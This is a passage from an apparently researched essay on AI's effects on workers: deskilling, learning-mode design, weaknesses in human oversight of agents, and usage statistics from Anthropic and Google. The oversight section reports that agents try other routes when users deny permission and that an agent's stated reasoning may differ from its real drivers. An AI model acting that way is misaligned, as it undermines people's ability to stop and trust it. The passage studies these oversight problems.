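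Support workers may have learned when the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study didn't because customers' problems recur. A support worker who reads a good answer to a billing question and sends it will soon get a similar question and may remember the answer, but a programmer can paste in a finished solution and move on without reading it.

Top performers have less to learn from an AI assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When the best workers used AI, they took longer to respond, and more of their customers immediately contacted customer service again. This shows that the AI hindered these workers, but it doesn't show that they lost any skill, because the experiment measured their performance while they were using the AI.

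### What trials with students add

Most trials that measure learning have used students. In the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers they drew on. Students tended to learn more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Schwartz noted in an Education Week article on the review, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), that almost all of the findings came with caveats.

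One trial in the review shows both patterns. Contractor and Reyes had 211 US undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI knew more about the topic right afterward and a week later. But students who had used it mainly to draft the essay lost their advantage when they later wrote one alone. As with the programmers, the students chose how to use the AI, so comparing those who used it for explanations with those who used it for drafting gives weaker evidence than comparing students with and without AI.

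Rismanchian and colleagues got around that difficulty by comparing two kinds of homework problems on an online math platform. Some were text, which is easy to paste into a chatbot, and others used graphs, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practicing the text problems than the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems, relative to graph problems, in supervised tests. This fits the idea that students had let AI do the practice they needed.

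Deming is more optimistic after reading 75 studies, of which 49 were broadly positive, 16 mixed or null, and 10 negative. Among the 14 with plans clearly published in advance, nine were positive, about the same share, so Deming doubts that researchers are hiding many bad results. But a company can't learn from a count of positive studies how much its own staff would learn. Averages across studies need particular caution because Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that an audit found serious flaws in research that pools such results.

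Walker and colleagues found no answer yet to whether learning gains last. Students also differ from employees, who may have to finish the work today even if they learn nothing from it.

### Which design choices protect learning

Product teams and employers can help people keep or gain skills in several ways, but there is little evidence that some of the most popular ones work.

| Design choice | Evidence that it helps | What it costs | Who pays first |
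|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | Moderate: several positive trials, but some null results | Reading time | Employer, or a worker paid by the job |
| Give hints before the answer | Mixed: two trials point in opposite directions | A slower result | Employer and anyone waiting for the result |
| Require a first attempt | Weak: no clear effect on learning | Time spent on attempts and errors | Employer or worker |
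| Offer a learning mode | Promising in schools, uncertain at work | A slower result | Whoever turns it on |
| Have juniors and seniors review AI drafts together | Indirect: one small trial of human partners | Senior staff's time | Employer |
| Schedule work without AI | Mostly an analogy with aviation | Lower output, perhaps worse results | Employer, and sometimes patients or customers |

Explanations have the best evidence for keeping skills, but they have to be good and people have to read them. In a trial covered by the Stanford review, Cao and colleagues gave 199 US college students feedback from OpenAI's GPT-5. Some students immediately got the correct answer with an explanation, while others got encouragement and hints before the answer. The students given hints reported more mental effort and submitted more attempts, but scored lower on the final test.

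By contrast, the tutor in Turkey that withheld answers did better than the ordinary chatbot. But teachers had also given it guidance, whereas Cao's AI wrote its own hints. Bastani and colleagues tested hints and teachers' guidance together, so their experiment can't show which one protected learning. A company that merely hides the answer may frustrate its staff without teaching them anything. It would do better to have an experienced employee write down the mistakes people usually make and how to explain them.

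Deming recommends that students do their own thinking before they turn to AI, but two trials with US college students found no significant learning benefit from requiring an attempt before giving access to AI, or from offering help unprompted when students seemed to be struggling. A smaller trial with 42 undergraduates found that those who had to answer first considered the AI less credible. That could reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even if people learn no more.

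Designers can also limit when a tool offers help. In a Spanish trial, university students whose access to AI depended on how they were doing scored higher on a reading test than students with unrestricted access. But the students with limited access did no better than students without AI, so the limits may have prevented harm without adding much benefit.

Several current products have learning modes, including ChatGPT's Study Mode and the Learning and Explanatory modes in Anthropic's Claude Code (Shen and Tamkin). The most encouraging trial tested Google's Gemini Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, and Deming reports that it found "huge learning gains in math". Teachers used it in half of their math lessons for eight weeks. They set the objectives and led class discussions, and students worked in pairs. A programmer who uses a learning mode alone has none of that support and can turn the mode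 off when a deadline is close.

Making people show they understand may matter as much as the tutoring. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a math program for US middle school students. The tutor improved results on practiced material only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Even then, the trial found no significant overall gain on a later test. A coding tool could similarly ask new programmers to predict what a change will do before accepting it, but a company should test this on its own staff before requiring it.

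When juniors and seniors review AI drafts together, the senior can ask why the junior accepted a paragraph or a line of code, and can explain errors that neither the junior nor the AI noticed. In the closest trial, by Gardella and colleagues, 22 less experienced programmers worked with either GitHub Copilot or a human partner, then repeated the tasks alone about a week later. Copilot helped more than a human partner did, but performance also fell more when the programmers later worked without it. This only weakly supports joint review, because the human partners weren't reviewing AI drafts.

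Having a senior colleague present may not be enough, either. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional software developers, links incomplete checking of AI-written code to a loss of understanding. It also finds that seniority doesn't reliably make people good at working with AI. Shared team conventions helped developers understand the code too, probably because familiar rules make it easier to read.

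AI could help senior workers review juniors' work in less time. In a US university trial, teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback without spending more time on it. Their students revised their work better but did no better on a later test. Similarly, more comments from seniors may improve juniors' drafts without improving their skills.

Regular work without AI is the most direct way to practice. Fortune compares the colonoscopy result with aviation, where professionals have relied on automation at the expense of safety. But the doctors in the Polish study still did some colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than before. If AI did cause the decline, occasional unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. Practice would probably work better if someone also told the doctors what they had missed.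 Even without feedback, unaided work lets an employer notice that a skill is fading.

### Who pays for practice

Shen and Tamkin's trial gives a rough idea of how much time asking for explanations adds. People who had the AI write everything took 19.5 minutes, while those who asked for explanations took 24 minutes, or 23 percent longer. The group without AI took about 23 minutes, so asking for explanations eliminated the time AI could have saved but took only slightly longer than working without it.

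Suppose a claims adjuster handles ten claims a day with AI and eight without it. Working without AI one day in ten to keep up their skills would cut the adjuster's output over ten days from 100 claims to 98. An employer that pays a salary would bear that loss, but a freelancer paid per claim would lose 2 percent of their income. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers are especially exposed to deskilling because they lack the mentoring and support that employees can get.

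An employer that trains its workers may not get the full benefit, because an adjuster who becomes good at spotting fraud can take that skill to a competitor. Each firm would therefore prefer to hire people whom another firm has trained. A firm that hires fewer juniors saves even more on training, but it may later struggle to find experienced staff. A professional body could solve part of this problem by requiring everyone to pass a test without AI, so that no firm gains an advantage by skipping practice.

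Having workers practice without AI can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. If AI helps a doctor find adenomas, the doctor is more likely to miss one in a patient examined on a day scheduled without AI. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors practice on recorded examinations, or by having them look first and then turn on the AI before the examination ends.

### Which skills are worth keeping

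Some skills aren't worth this expense. Few clients, for example, would pay accountants to practice the arithmetic that software now does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that a person with AI is often more capable than before, even if they are less capable without it. It also argues that the field evidence for lasting harm is still limited compared with the record of earlier technologies.

This is a good objection to preserving every skill, but a skill is still worth keeping if people need it to notice and correct the AI's errors, take over when the AI fails, or learn harder work that they will still do themselves.

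| Skill | Needed for oversight? | Needed if the AI fails? | Needed to learn harder work? | Worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a library's exact commands | Rarely | No, because a programmer can look them up | A little | Probably not |
| Working out why a program fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spotting adenomas | Yes | Yes, because the examination is already under way | Yes, for difficult cases | Yes |
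| Knowing a city's streets as a ride-hailing driver | Occasionally | Seldom, because the driver can ask for directions | No | Probably not |

Shen and Tamkin used similar reasoning to design their quiz. They left out questions about writing code because AI or a web search can easily correct small mistakes in it. Instead, they tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the ideas behind the library.

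It is hardest to tell which skills people need for learning harder work, because a dull task can teach something nobody planned. In the Trio trial, people could fix a misspelled name without learning much, but to fix errors in how they had combined Trio's functions, they had to work out how the library runs several jobs at once. A coding tool for beginners could save them some time by correcting typos automatically, while leaving them the errors that seem to teach something, with an explanation available.

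Not every worker has to keep every useful skill. A few well-trained people may be enough to take over an office's work during an outage. But every adjuster who approves claims that the AI has assessed needs to be able to recognize a bad assessment.

An employer can then compare the cost of practice with the losses it prevents. Suppose the adjuster's work is worth $60,000 a year and practice takes up 2 percent of it, which costs $1,200. If practice lets the adjuster catch one more $5,000 error every two years, it saves $2,500 a year and is worth the cost. If a better model makes that error only once in ten years, practice saves $500 a year, and the employer could stop maintaining the skill unless people still need it to learn something harder.

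## Keeping human oversight effective

Human oversight is a person's actual ability to notice, stop and correct what an AI system does. It takes more than skill, since an insurance adjuster who knows how to spot a bad assessment may still approve one after two hundred good ones. A person can also hold any of the three positions that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes and still oversee very little. Someone in the loop approves each decision, someone on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and someone over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results.

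Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control systems. The more an automatic system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, yet they have to take over when it fails. Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that AI agents create the same problem, so overseeing them gradually makes people worse at it.

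### Why people approve things they shouldn't

Automation bias depends partly on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favorable view of AI.

It is less clear how much this affects professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Lack of interest may therefore explain some of the bias in laboratory studies. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when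 they saw an AI's wrong answer.

People also lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and why it matters. A programmer who comes back to 600 lines written by an agent has to work out why each line is there, which they would already know if they had written the code themselves. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

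Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a short command but not what it would do to the user's files. All the reports are of failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval works well.

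*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company that mistakes those approvals for a sign of trust could loosen its controls when people have already stopped checking the AI's work.

Some reviewers also lack the authority to refuse. A clerk who can reject a payment only by missing the day's target has little power to reject it. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to override or disregard a system's output, but a manager can discourage them from doing so without changing the software. Refusing a single step may not be enough either, because agents typically try another way to finish the task when a user denies permission. A user who objects to the task itself needs a way to stop all of it.

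### An experiment with hidden errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice an agent's errors when nothing warns them. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the last two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden error, such as mishandling an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

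Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners caught 17 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

Failed checks made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after one with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Eleven cases from six people are too few for a precise estimate, but a single success by the agent may be enough to make people relax again.

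### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Participants in that experiment had one agent each and could take their time, but people at Anthropic supervise far more work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that employees directed in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the full report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The calculation adds up the hours of agents running at the same time, leaves out waits longer than 30 minutes and assumes a 40-hour work week.

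If employees spent all their time supervising agents, they would have an average of 10 minutes for each hour of agent work, and about three minutes in research.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also estimates how long employees in several departments would need to read everything their agents write. At 250 words a minute, non-technical staff would need half the work week.

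| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent the whole week reading would get through about 9 percent of what an agent produces. Nobody needs to read all of it, but someone has to decide which parts to read.

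Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for people. The Korean summary and Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, describe the figure the same way. The Fortune article's summary line instead attributes 80 percent of "session delays" to agents waiting for people, which isn't what the study measured. The figure doesn't show what people were doing while the agents waited. They could have been checking the agent's work, answering another agent or taking a break.

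What the study calls "meta-work", such as planning for agents, monitoring them and building dashboards, rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive sessions. Some employees have one agent review another's output. Agents are also bad at showing what is urgent. One engineer compared them to children who report an unopened juice box with as much alarm as a bleeding finger. Some employees therefore have one agent sort other agents' requests.

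Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's new technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of its technical staff. Their share barely changed in non-technical departments. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise.

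These figures are shares, and Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and still hires more technical staff than before. So it probably employs more junior technical staff than it used to. But Hochstein worries that an industry without juniors will run out of seniors, whose judgment companies now want for supervising agents. Anthropic concedes that none of its measures to protect staff address the slowdown in junior hiring. Anthropic may not be unusual. Its *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also found few layoffs but reduced hiring.

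Somewhat reassuringly, engineers in the study deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code that the same person had written by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. But people reverse only the errors they notice, so this measure of quality could look good simply because nobody is checking closely.

Anthropic also has an interest in how the results look. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the report's motives and framing before an expected stock market listing. That is a good reason to be cautious about the claim that AI caused the changes in hiring and output, since the company was growing so fast anyway. The reading times are harder to dispute because calculating them takes only a word count and a reading speed.

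### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asked for approval 84 percent less often when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed area that limits what it can affect. The sandbox protects people only if someone has set its limits correctly, and the figure doesn't show whether users read the remaining requests more carefully.

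Risk-based review goes further by sending only the riskier actions to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes it as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but had found no product that used it as of May 2026. It makes sense in theory but needs testing in real work.

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs, in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask to see it. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they were just shown suggestions with explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which makes cognitive forcing hard to sell.

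Neither this experiment nor the later trials that made students attempt a problem first shows whether requiring predictions would help someone supervise an agent through hundreds of actions. Predicting every action would be too tedious, so a team would do better to try it only before a few that can't be undone.

Explanations have a weaker record against automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. An agent's stated reasoning may also differ from what drove its actions. An explanation is more useful if it gives the reviewer something to check, which is the idea behind white-box agents.

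Uncertainty flags mark the places where an AI is likely to be wrong. The failed checks in the Python experiment worked like near-perfect flags, and participants readily spotted the faulty code. But passed checks seem to have given people false reassurance, so a team that flags doubtful actions also has to test the unflagged ones. If the flags are based on the model's own confidence, an overconfident model will also leave its worst mistakes unmarked.

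The most direct way to measure reviewers' vigilance is to plant known errors and count how many they catch, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. Planting errors may also improve vigilance if reviewers see their results. In the experiment, participants caught 28 percent of hidden errors in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after learning how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and participants' confidence stayed about the same. A company would have to make sure that planted errors can't do any damage if reviewers miss them.

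AI reviewers are the only remedy that can keep up with the volume of agents' work. But the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried was far more lenient than its human judges. A reviewer based on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots. For now, it seems safer to use AI reviewers to choose what people check than to replace human reviewers, and to measure what the AI reviewers miss.

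### Checking everything or checking what is flagged

An invented example shows when it is better to review fewer actions. An agent takes 500 actions, of which 10 are errors. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action needs about 4.2 hours. If the reviewer catches half of the errors at that speed, they catch 5.

Now suppose that software flags 50 of the actions, including 8 of the 10 errors. The reviewer spends three minutes on each flagged action, 2.5 hours in total, and catches 90 percent of the errors among them. That comes to 7.2 errors on average, in much less time.

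The result depends on how many of the errors the flags cover.

| Method | Errors caught, out of 10 | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 500 actions quickly | 5.0 | 4.2 hours |
| Check 50 flagged actions, flags cover 80% of errors | 7.2 | 2.5 hours |
| Check 50 flagged actions, flags cover 56% of errors | 5.0 | 2.5 hours |
| Check 50 flagged actions, flags cover 40% of errors | 3.6 | 2.5 hours |
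| Check 50 actions chosen at random | 0.9 | 2.5 hours |

If the flags cover less than about 56 percent of the errors, a reviewer catches more errors by checking everything than by checking only the flagged items. At 40 percent coverage, however, checking only the flagged items still catches more errors per hour, which could mislead a manager who looks only at efficiency.

The reviewer could also use the 100 minutes saved to check 200 of the unflagged actions for 30 seconds each. With good flags, this raises the number of errors caught from 7.2 to about 7.6. With flags that cover only 40 percent of the errors, the number rises from 3.6 to about 4.9, almost as many as the reviewer would catch by checking everything. If the reviewer picks the 200 actions at random, these checks also give some idea of how many errors the flags miss.

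The example treats all errors as equally bad. If an unflagged error could delete a customer database, the reviewer should see every action of that type, however rarely it goes wrong. The 50 percent catch rate is also probably too high for someone checking 500 actions in a row for over four hours.

### Speed against oversight

Careful review takes time that AI was supposed to save. In the Python experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the error, but participants also had to look long enough to find it.

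The conflict between saving time and checking AI's work is worst on difficult tasks. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Peter McCrory of Anthropic says that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks. AI also produces its biggest productivity gains on complex work. Suppose a company's agent cuts a six-hour analysis to 10 minutes, and an expert needs 90 minutes to check it. The company saves 4 hours and 20 minutes with the check and 5 hours and 50 minutes without it. If the company measures only speed, skipping the check will look like an improvement until an error gets through.

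One Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. When agents spend 80 percent of a session waiting, managers may be tempted to remove approvals. Removing them does little harm where people can easily undo a mistake, but elsewhere the wait may give someone time to think. Hochstein notes that Anthropic's study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

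A company could instead limit the number of actions it runs to what its reviewers can handle. In the example with flagged actions, a reviewer needs 2.5 hours for every 500 actions. A reviewer who can work carefully for five hours a day can therefore support 1,000 actions a day. To run more, the company would need more reviewers, better flags or safer actions.

### What to log

A company can't tell from its approval rate whether its human review works, so other records are more useful. If reviewers approve 99 percent of an agent's actions, the agent may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

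| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught, by type | Whether reviewers notice mistakes |
| Errors discovered after approval | Which real mistakes got through, though only those someone later found |
| Errors in a random sample of unflagged actions | Whether the flags miss too much |
| Requests per reviewer, and time spent on each | Whether people had time to read what they approved |
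| Rejections, and how often a manager overruled them | Whether reviewers have the authority to refuse |

The company needs to plant enough errors to estimate the catch rate reliably. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 30 to 70 percent. If they catch 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent. The company should therefore combine results from a whole team over several months, which also makes it harder to use them against one person who had a bad day. It should still report each type of error separately. In the Python experiment, the share caught ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest.

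Logs of general activity are much less useful. Typing speed and cursor movements didn't distinguish participants who caught an error from those who missed it, and eye tracking and heart rate weren't reliable signs either. The clearest difference was that participants weren't typing for 62 percent of their time on tasks where they caught the error, compared with 43 percent where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses. Monitoring software like Teleperformance's, which marks employees as idle when they stop typing for too long, could penalize the most careful reviewers.

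## What happens when the tools reach workplaces

A product team can make a tool wait for approval before acting, but its users can turn that setting off immediately. Even if they leave it on, their employer decides what to do with the time the tool saves. AI companies can see what people ask for because the conversations pass through their systems. To learn what employers do afterward, researchers need interviews and employment statistics, which are much less informative about any one product.

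### How a conversation gets its label

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so the companies use a language model to label them. The model matches each conversation, or group of similar ones, to a list of tasks people do in each occupation, then classifies how the person and the AI divided the work.

Since 2025, Anthropic has sorted conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user has Claude complete a task with little or no further input. The June 2026 edition includes two patterns of automation. In one, the user gives a single instruction, such as "translate this document". In the other, called a feedback loop, the user might have Claude edit an email and then ask for a more casual version. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user learns something,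 works through a task with Claude or gets feedback from it.

Google's definition of automation is narrower. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, count a request as automation only if the AI is supposed to carry out the core task, or a major part of it, from start to finish. They have four other categories for requests that leave more to the person. The two sets of definitions would probably sort some ordinary requests like this:

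| Request | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Translate this document | Automation | Automation, if translation is the task |
| Edit my email, then make it more casual | Automation | Review and refinement |
| Draft a report that I will finish | Automation, if the user just takes the draft | Partial drafting |
| Help me think through a pricing strategy | Augmentation | Ideation and strategy |
| Explain this tax rule | Augmentation | Information retrieval and learning |

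Google would therefore report less automation than Anthropic even if both looked at the same conversations.

Labeling a conversation "automation" or "augmentation" doesn't show whether anyone lost work. A paralegal who has Claude translate a letter may spend the saved hour on another case, or the firm may hire one fewer paralegal next year, and the conversation looks the same either way. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs if workers produce more but customers don't buy more.

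Press reports sometimes confuse the share of uses that are automated with the share of companies that automate. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) said that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation". But Anthropic had found automation patterns in 77 percent of business *uses* that came through its API, which lets a company's software send requests to Claude without anyone typing them. If one company sent 770 automated requests a day and nine others together sent 230 that involved some back-and-forth, 77 percent of uses would be automated even though only one of the ten companies automated its requests.

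### Five editions of the Anthropic Economic Index

The first edition analyzed more than 4 million prompts, according to HR Dive. Anthropic's September 2025 edition added the API. The January 2026 edition began to measure more about each conversation, including how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded and how much autonomy it had. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports the share of augmentation in chat for the next two samples.

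| Edition | Chat on Claude.ai | API | Change in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 57% augmentation, 43% automation | Not covered | |
| September 2025 | About 50% automation | 77% automation | Adds business use through the API |
| January 2026 (data from November 2025) | 52% augmentation, 45% automation | Mostly automation | Adds complexity, success, autonomy and purpose |
| March 2026 (data from February 5–12) | 53% augmentation | Less automation than before | |
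| June 2026 | No overall split in the main text | No overall split in the main text | Samples every hour, groups chat with Cowork, classifies what Claude produces |

The chat figures have changed very little. The gap between chat and the API is much larger than that change, which is unsurprising because companies usually connect their software to Claude so that nobody has to type requests.

The trend in API traffic is harder to interpret. Anthropic's March 2026 edition says that augmentation rose slightly, while PPC Land says that automation fell sharply and attributes the drop to a change in how workflows were classified. If that explanation is right, the drop is poor evidence that businesses had started to keep more of the work for people.

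Even the steady chat figures could hide a change, because people can move their most automated work to another product. Suppose 45 of 100 chats are automated, and 20 of those move to Claude Code. The automated share of chats then falls from 45 percent to 31 percent (25 of the remaining 80), though people are handing over as much work as before.

The June edition is more useful for understanding design because it compares products. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About a third of that difference arose because people make different things with each product. The rest arose because people delegated more to Claude Code even when making the same kind of thing. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post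 or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single prompt.

Claude Code users also tend to choose stronger models, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among conversations using Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

This is some of the best evidence that people use a tool the way its designers intended. Claude Code is built to run on its own, and people do let it run. But they weren't randomly assigned to it. Someone who wants a blog post without a discussion may choose Claude Code for that reason, in which case their use of it reflects a preference they already had.

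Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their sessions. Those who automated more were more optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job, and they reported learning from AI about as often as everyone else. Anthropic concedes that these self-assessments can't rule out that skills are eroding. That caveat is worth taking seriously because students in the Turkish math trial misjudged how much they had learned.

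### Google's lower figure

Iscenko and colleagues analyzed 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI from two weeks in April 2026. People tried to automate a task from start to finish in less than 10 percent of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design. They did so in more than a quarter of conversations about routine cognitive work, which follows rules that someone could write down. For manual work, people overwhelmingly wanted information, such as car mechanics asking about testing components and rewiring systems.

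The difference from Anthropic's figures comes partly from the definitions and partly from the products. Google's data cover the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and unpaid API use. They exclude Google's coding product, Antigravity, and paid API use, which includes businesses that reach Gemini through Google Cloud. These omissions matter a lot because Anthropic found by far the most automation in business API traffic. The 10 percent figure is reasonable evidence about people who open a chat window or a search page, but almost none about companies that have built AI into their own systems.

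The labels are also rough. A Gemini model assigned each label to a summary of a whole cluster of conversations, and a cluster could mix several intentions. Iscenko and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

In Google's report, a task counts as using AI once at least 25 people anywhere in the world have tried it with Gemini. In the median occupation with any such task, 21 percent of tasks pass that threshold. Axios' *Google* (2026) reports this as the average worker using AI for only 21 percent of tasks, but the figure doesn't measure individual use. A worker may use AI for far fewer tasks, or spend most of the day on the one task where it helps.

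Both companies sell the product they are measuring. As Axios noted in January, Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. Google says its data don't support claims that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale, a finding that suits its interest in getting offices to adopt Gemini. Each company chose its categories and which products to include, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations, though I would not infer from these interests that either company has altered its numbers.

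### What 58 companies told Anthropic

Usage records don't show what happens after a conversation ends, so for *Working with AI*, Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, from start-ups to trucking firms and century-old manufacturers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that Anthropic chose the companies to get a varied group, so their answers can show what happens in some workplaces but not how common it is.

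*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account published by Huxiu, gives the most detailed figures. Among uses of AI for which people said who or what benefited, 55 percent increased the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs, and only 7 percent directly benefited employees. Most of the uses that benefited employees made work less tedious, and just 1 percent of all the uses gave people more time off.

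That last figure may be too low, because workers have reason to hide free time. One executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI had saved them because they wanted to spend the 10 hours a week walking their dogs. A legal assistant who used AI to write better letters than colleagues did refused to share the method, even when two partners asked. These benefits are not very secure, though, if employees have to hide them.

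Only two companies had automated jobs and laid people off, and another five had removed employees who firmly resisted AI. But two-thirds said they were hiring less because of AI. Some didn't replace people who left, and more found they could grow with fewer new hires than before. Nine had cut contracts for outside work such as software development and customer service, much of it done abroad. One financial firm dropped more than 100 overseas contractors, who wouldn't appear in a count of US layoffs.

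Six start-ups estimated that they would need four times as many employees, on average, without AI. With a payroll four times as large, some of these companies would have charged more, sold less or never opened, so the estimate doesn't mean that each of their workers has displaced three others.

Workers can also frustrate a plan without openly refusing it. One company introduced a document-review tool that was supposed to double its reviewers' speed and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90 percent. Some reviewers now finished a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade reviewers to accept twice the workload and considered offering gift cards. The project continued, but resistance kept the company from getting the savings the software made possible.

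The reviewers are hard to blame, given how management planned to use their extra speed. Companies also need experts to write the prompts and judge the output of the systems meant to replace those experts. One employee said cooperating with such a project would be like building their own coffin.

### The same model under two employers

A law firm in the study faced a similar choice but decided differently. AI could write first drafts of some legal documents that junior lawyers used to write from scratch. The firm worried that juniors who had never written a draft wouldn't be able to judge one, so it had them review and revise the AI's drafts with senior lawyers.

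At both companies, AI sped up work on documents, and people still checked the results. The first company planned to use the time saved to hire fewer people, while the law firm spent some of it on training, and no feature of Claude required either decision.

The comparison is imperfect because the jobs differ and many of the 58 companies use AI tools besides Claude, so the two workplaces may not have used the same software for these tasks. No one has tested whether the law firm's juniors are gaining the judgment the firm hopes for. Still, the comparison is closer than the one between Empowerment Companion and Amazon's Flex app, which different developers built for different purposes.

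Other employers used the time to move people to different work. Project managers at a construction company used to phone every site each morning and compile a daily report for clients. An agent now does that, and the managers talk to clients about the project's bigger problems. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, quotes Anthropic describing this strategy as shifting people's jobs toward tasks that AI can't do yet.

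AI also gave some managers closer control over employees. One supervisor started each day with an AI-written report on employees' workload and error rates, and could immediately ask why someone had slowed down during a particular hour. According to Huxiu, the uses that interviewees valued most tended to involve larger changes to jobs and workflows, so employers still have much to decide after the product team has finished.

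### What the employment figures show

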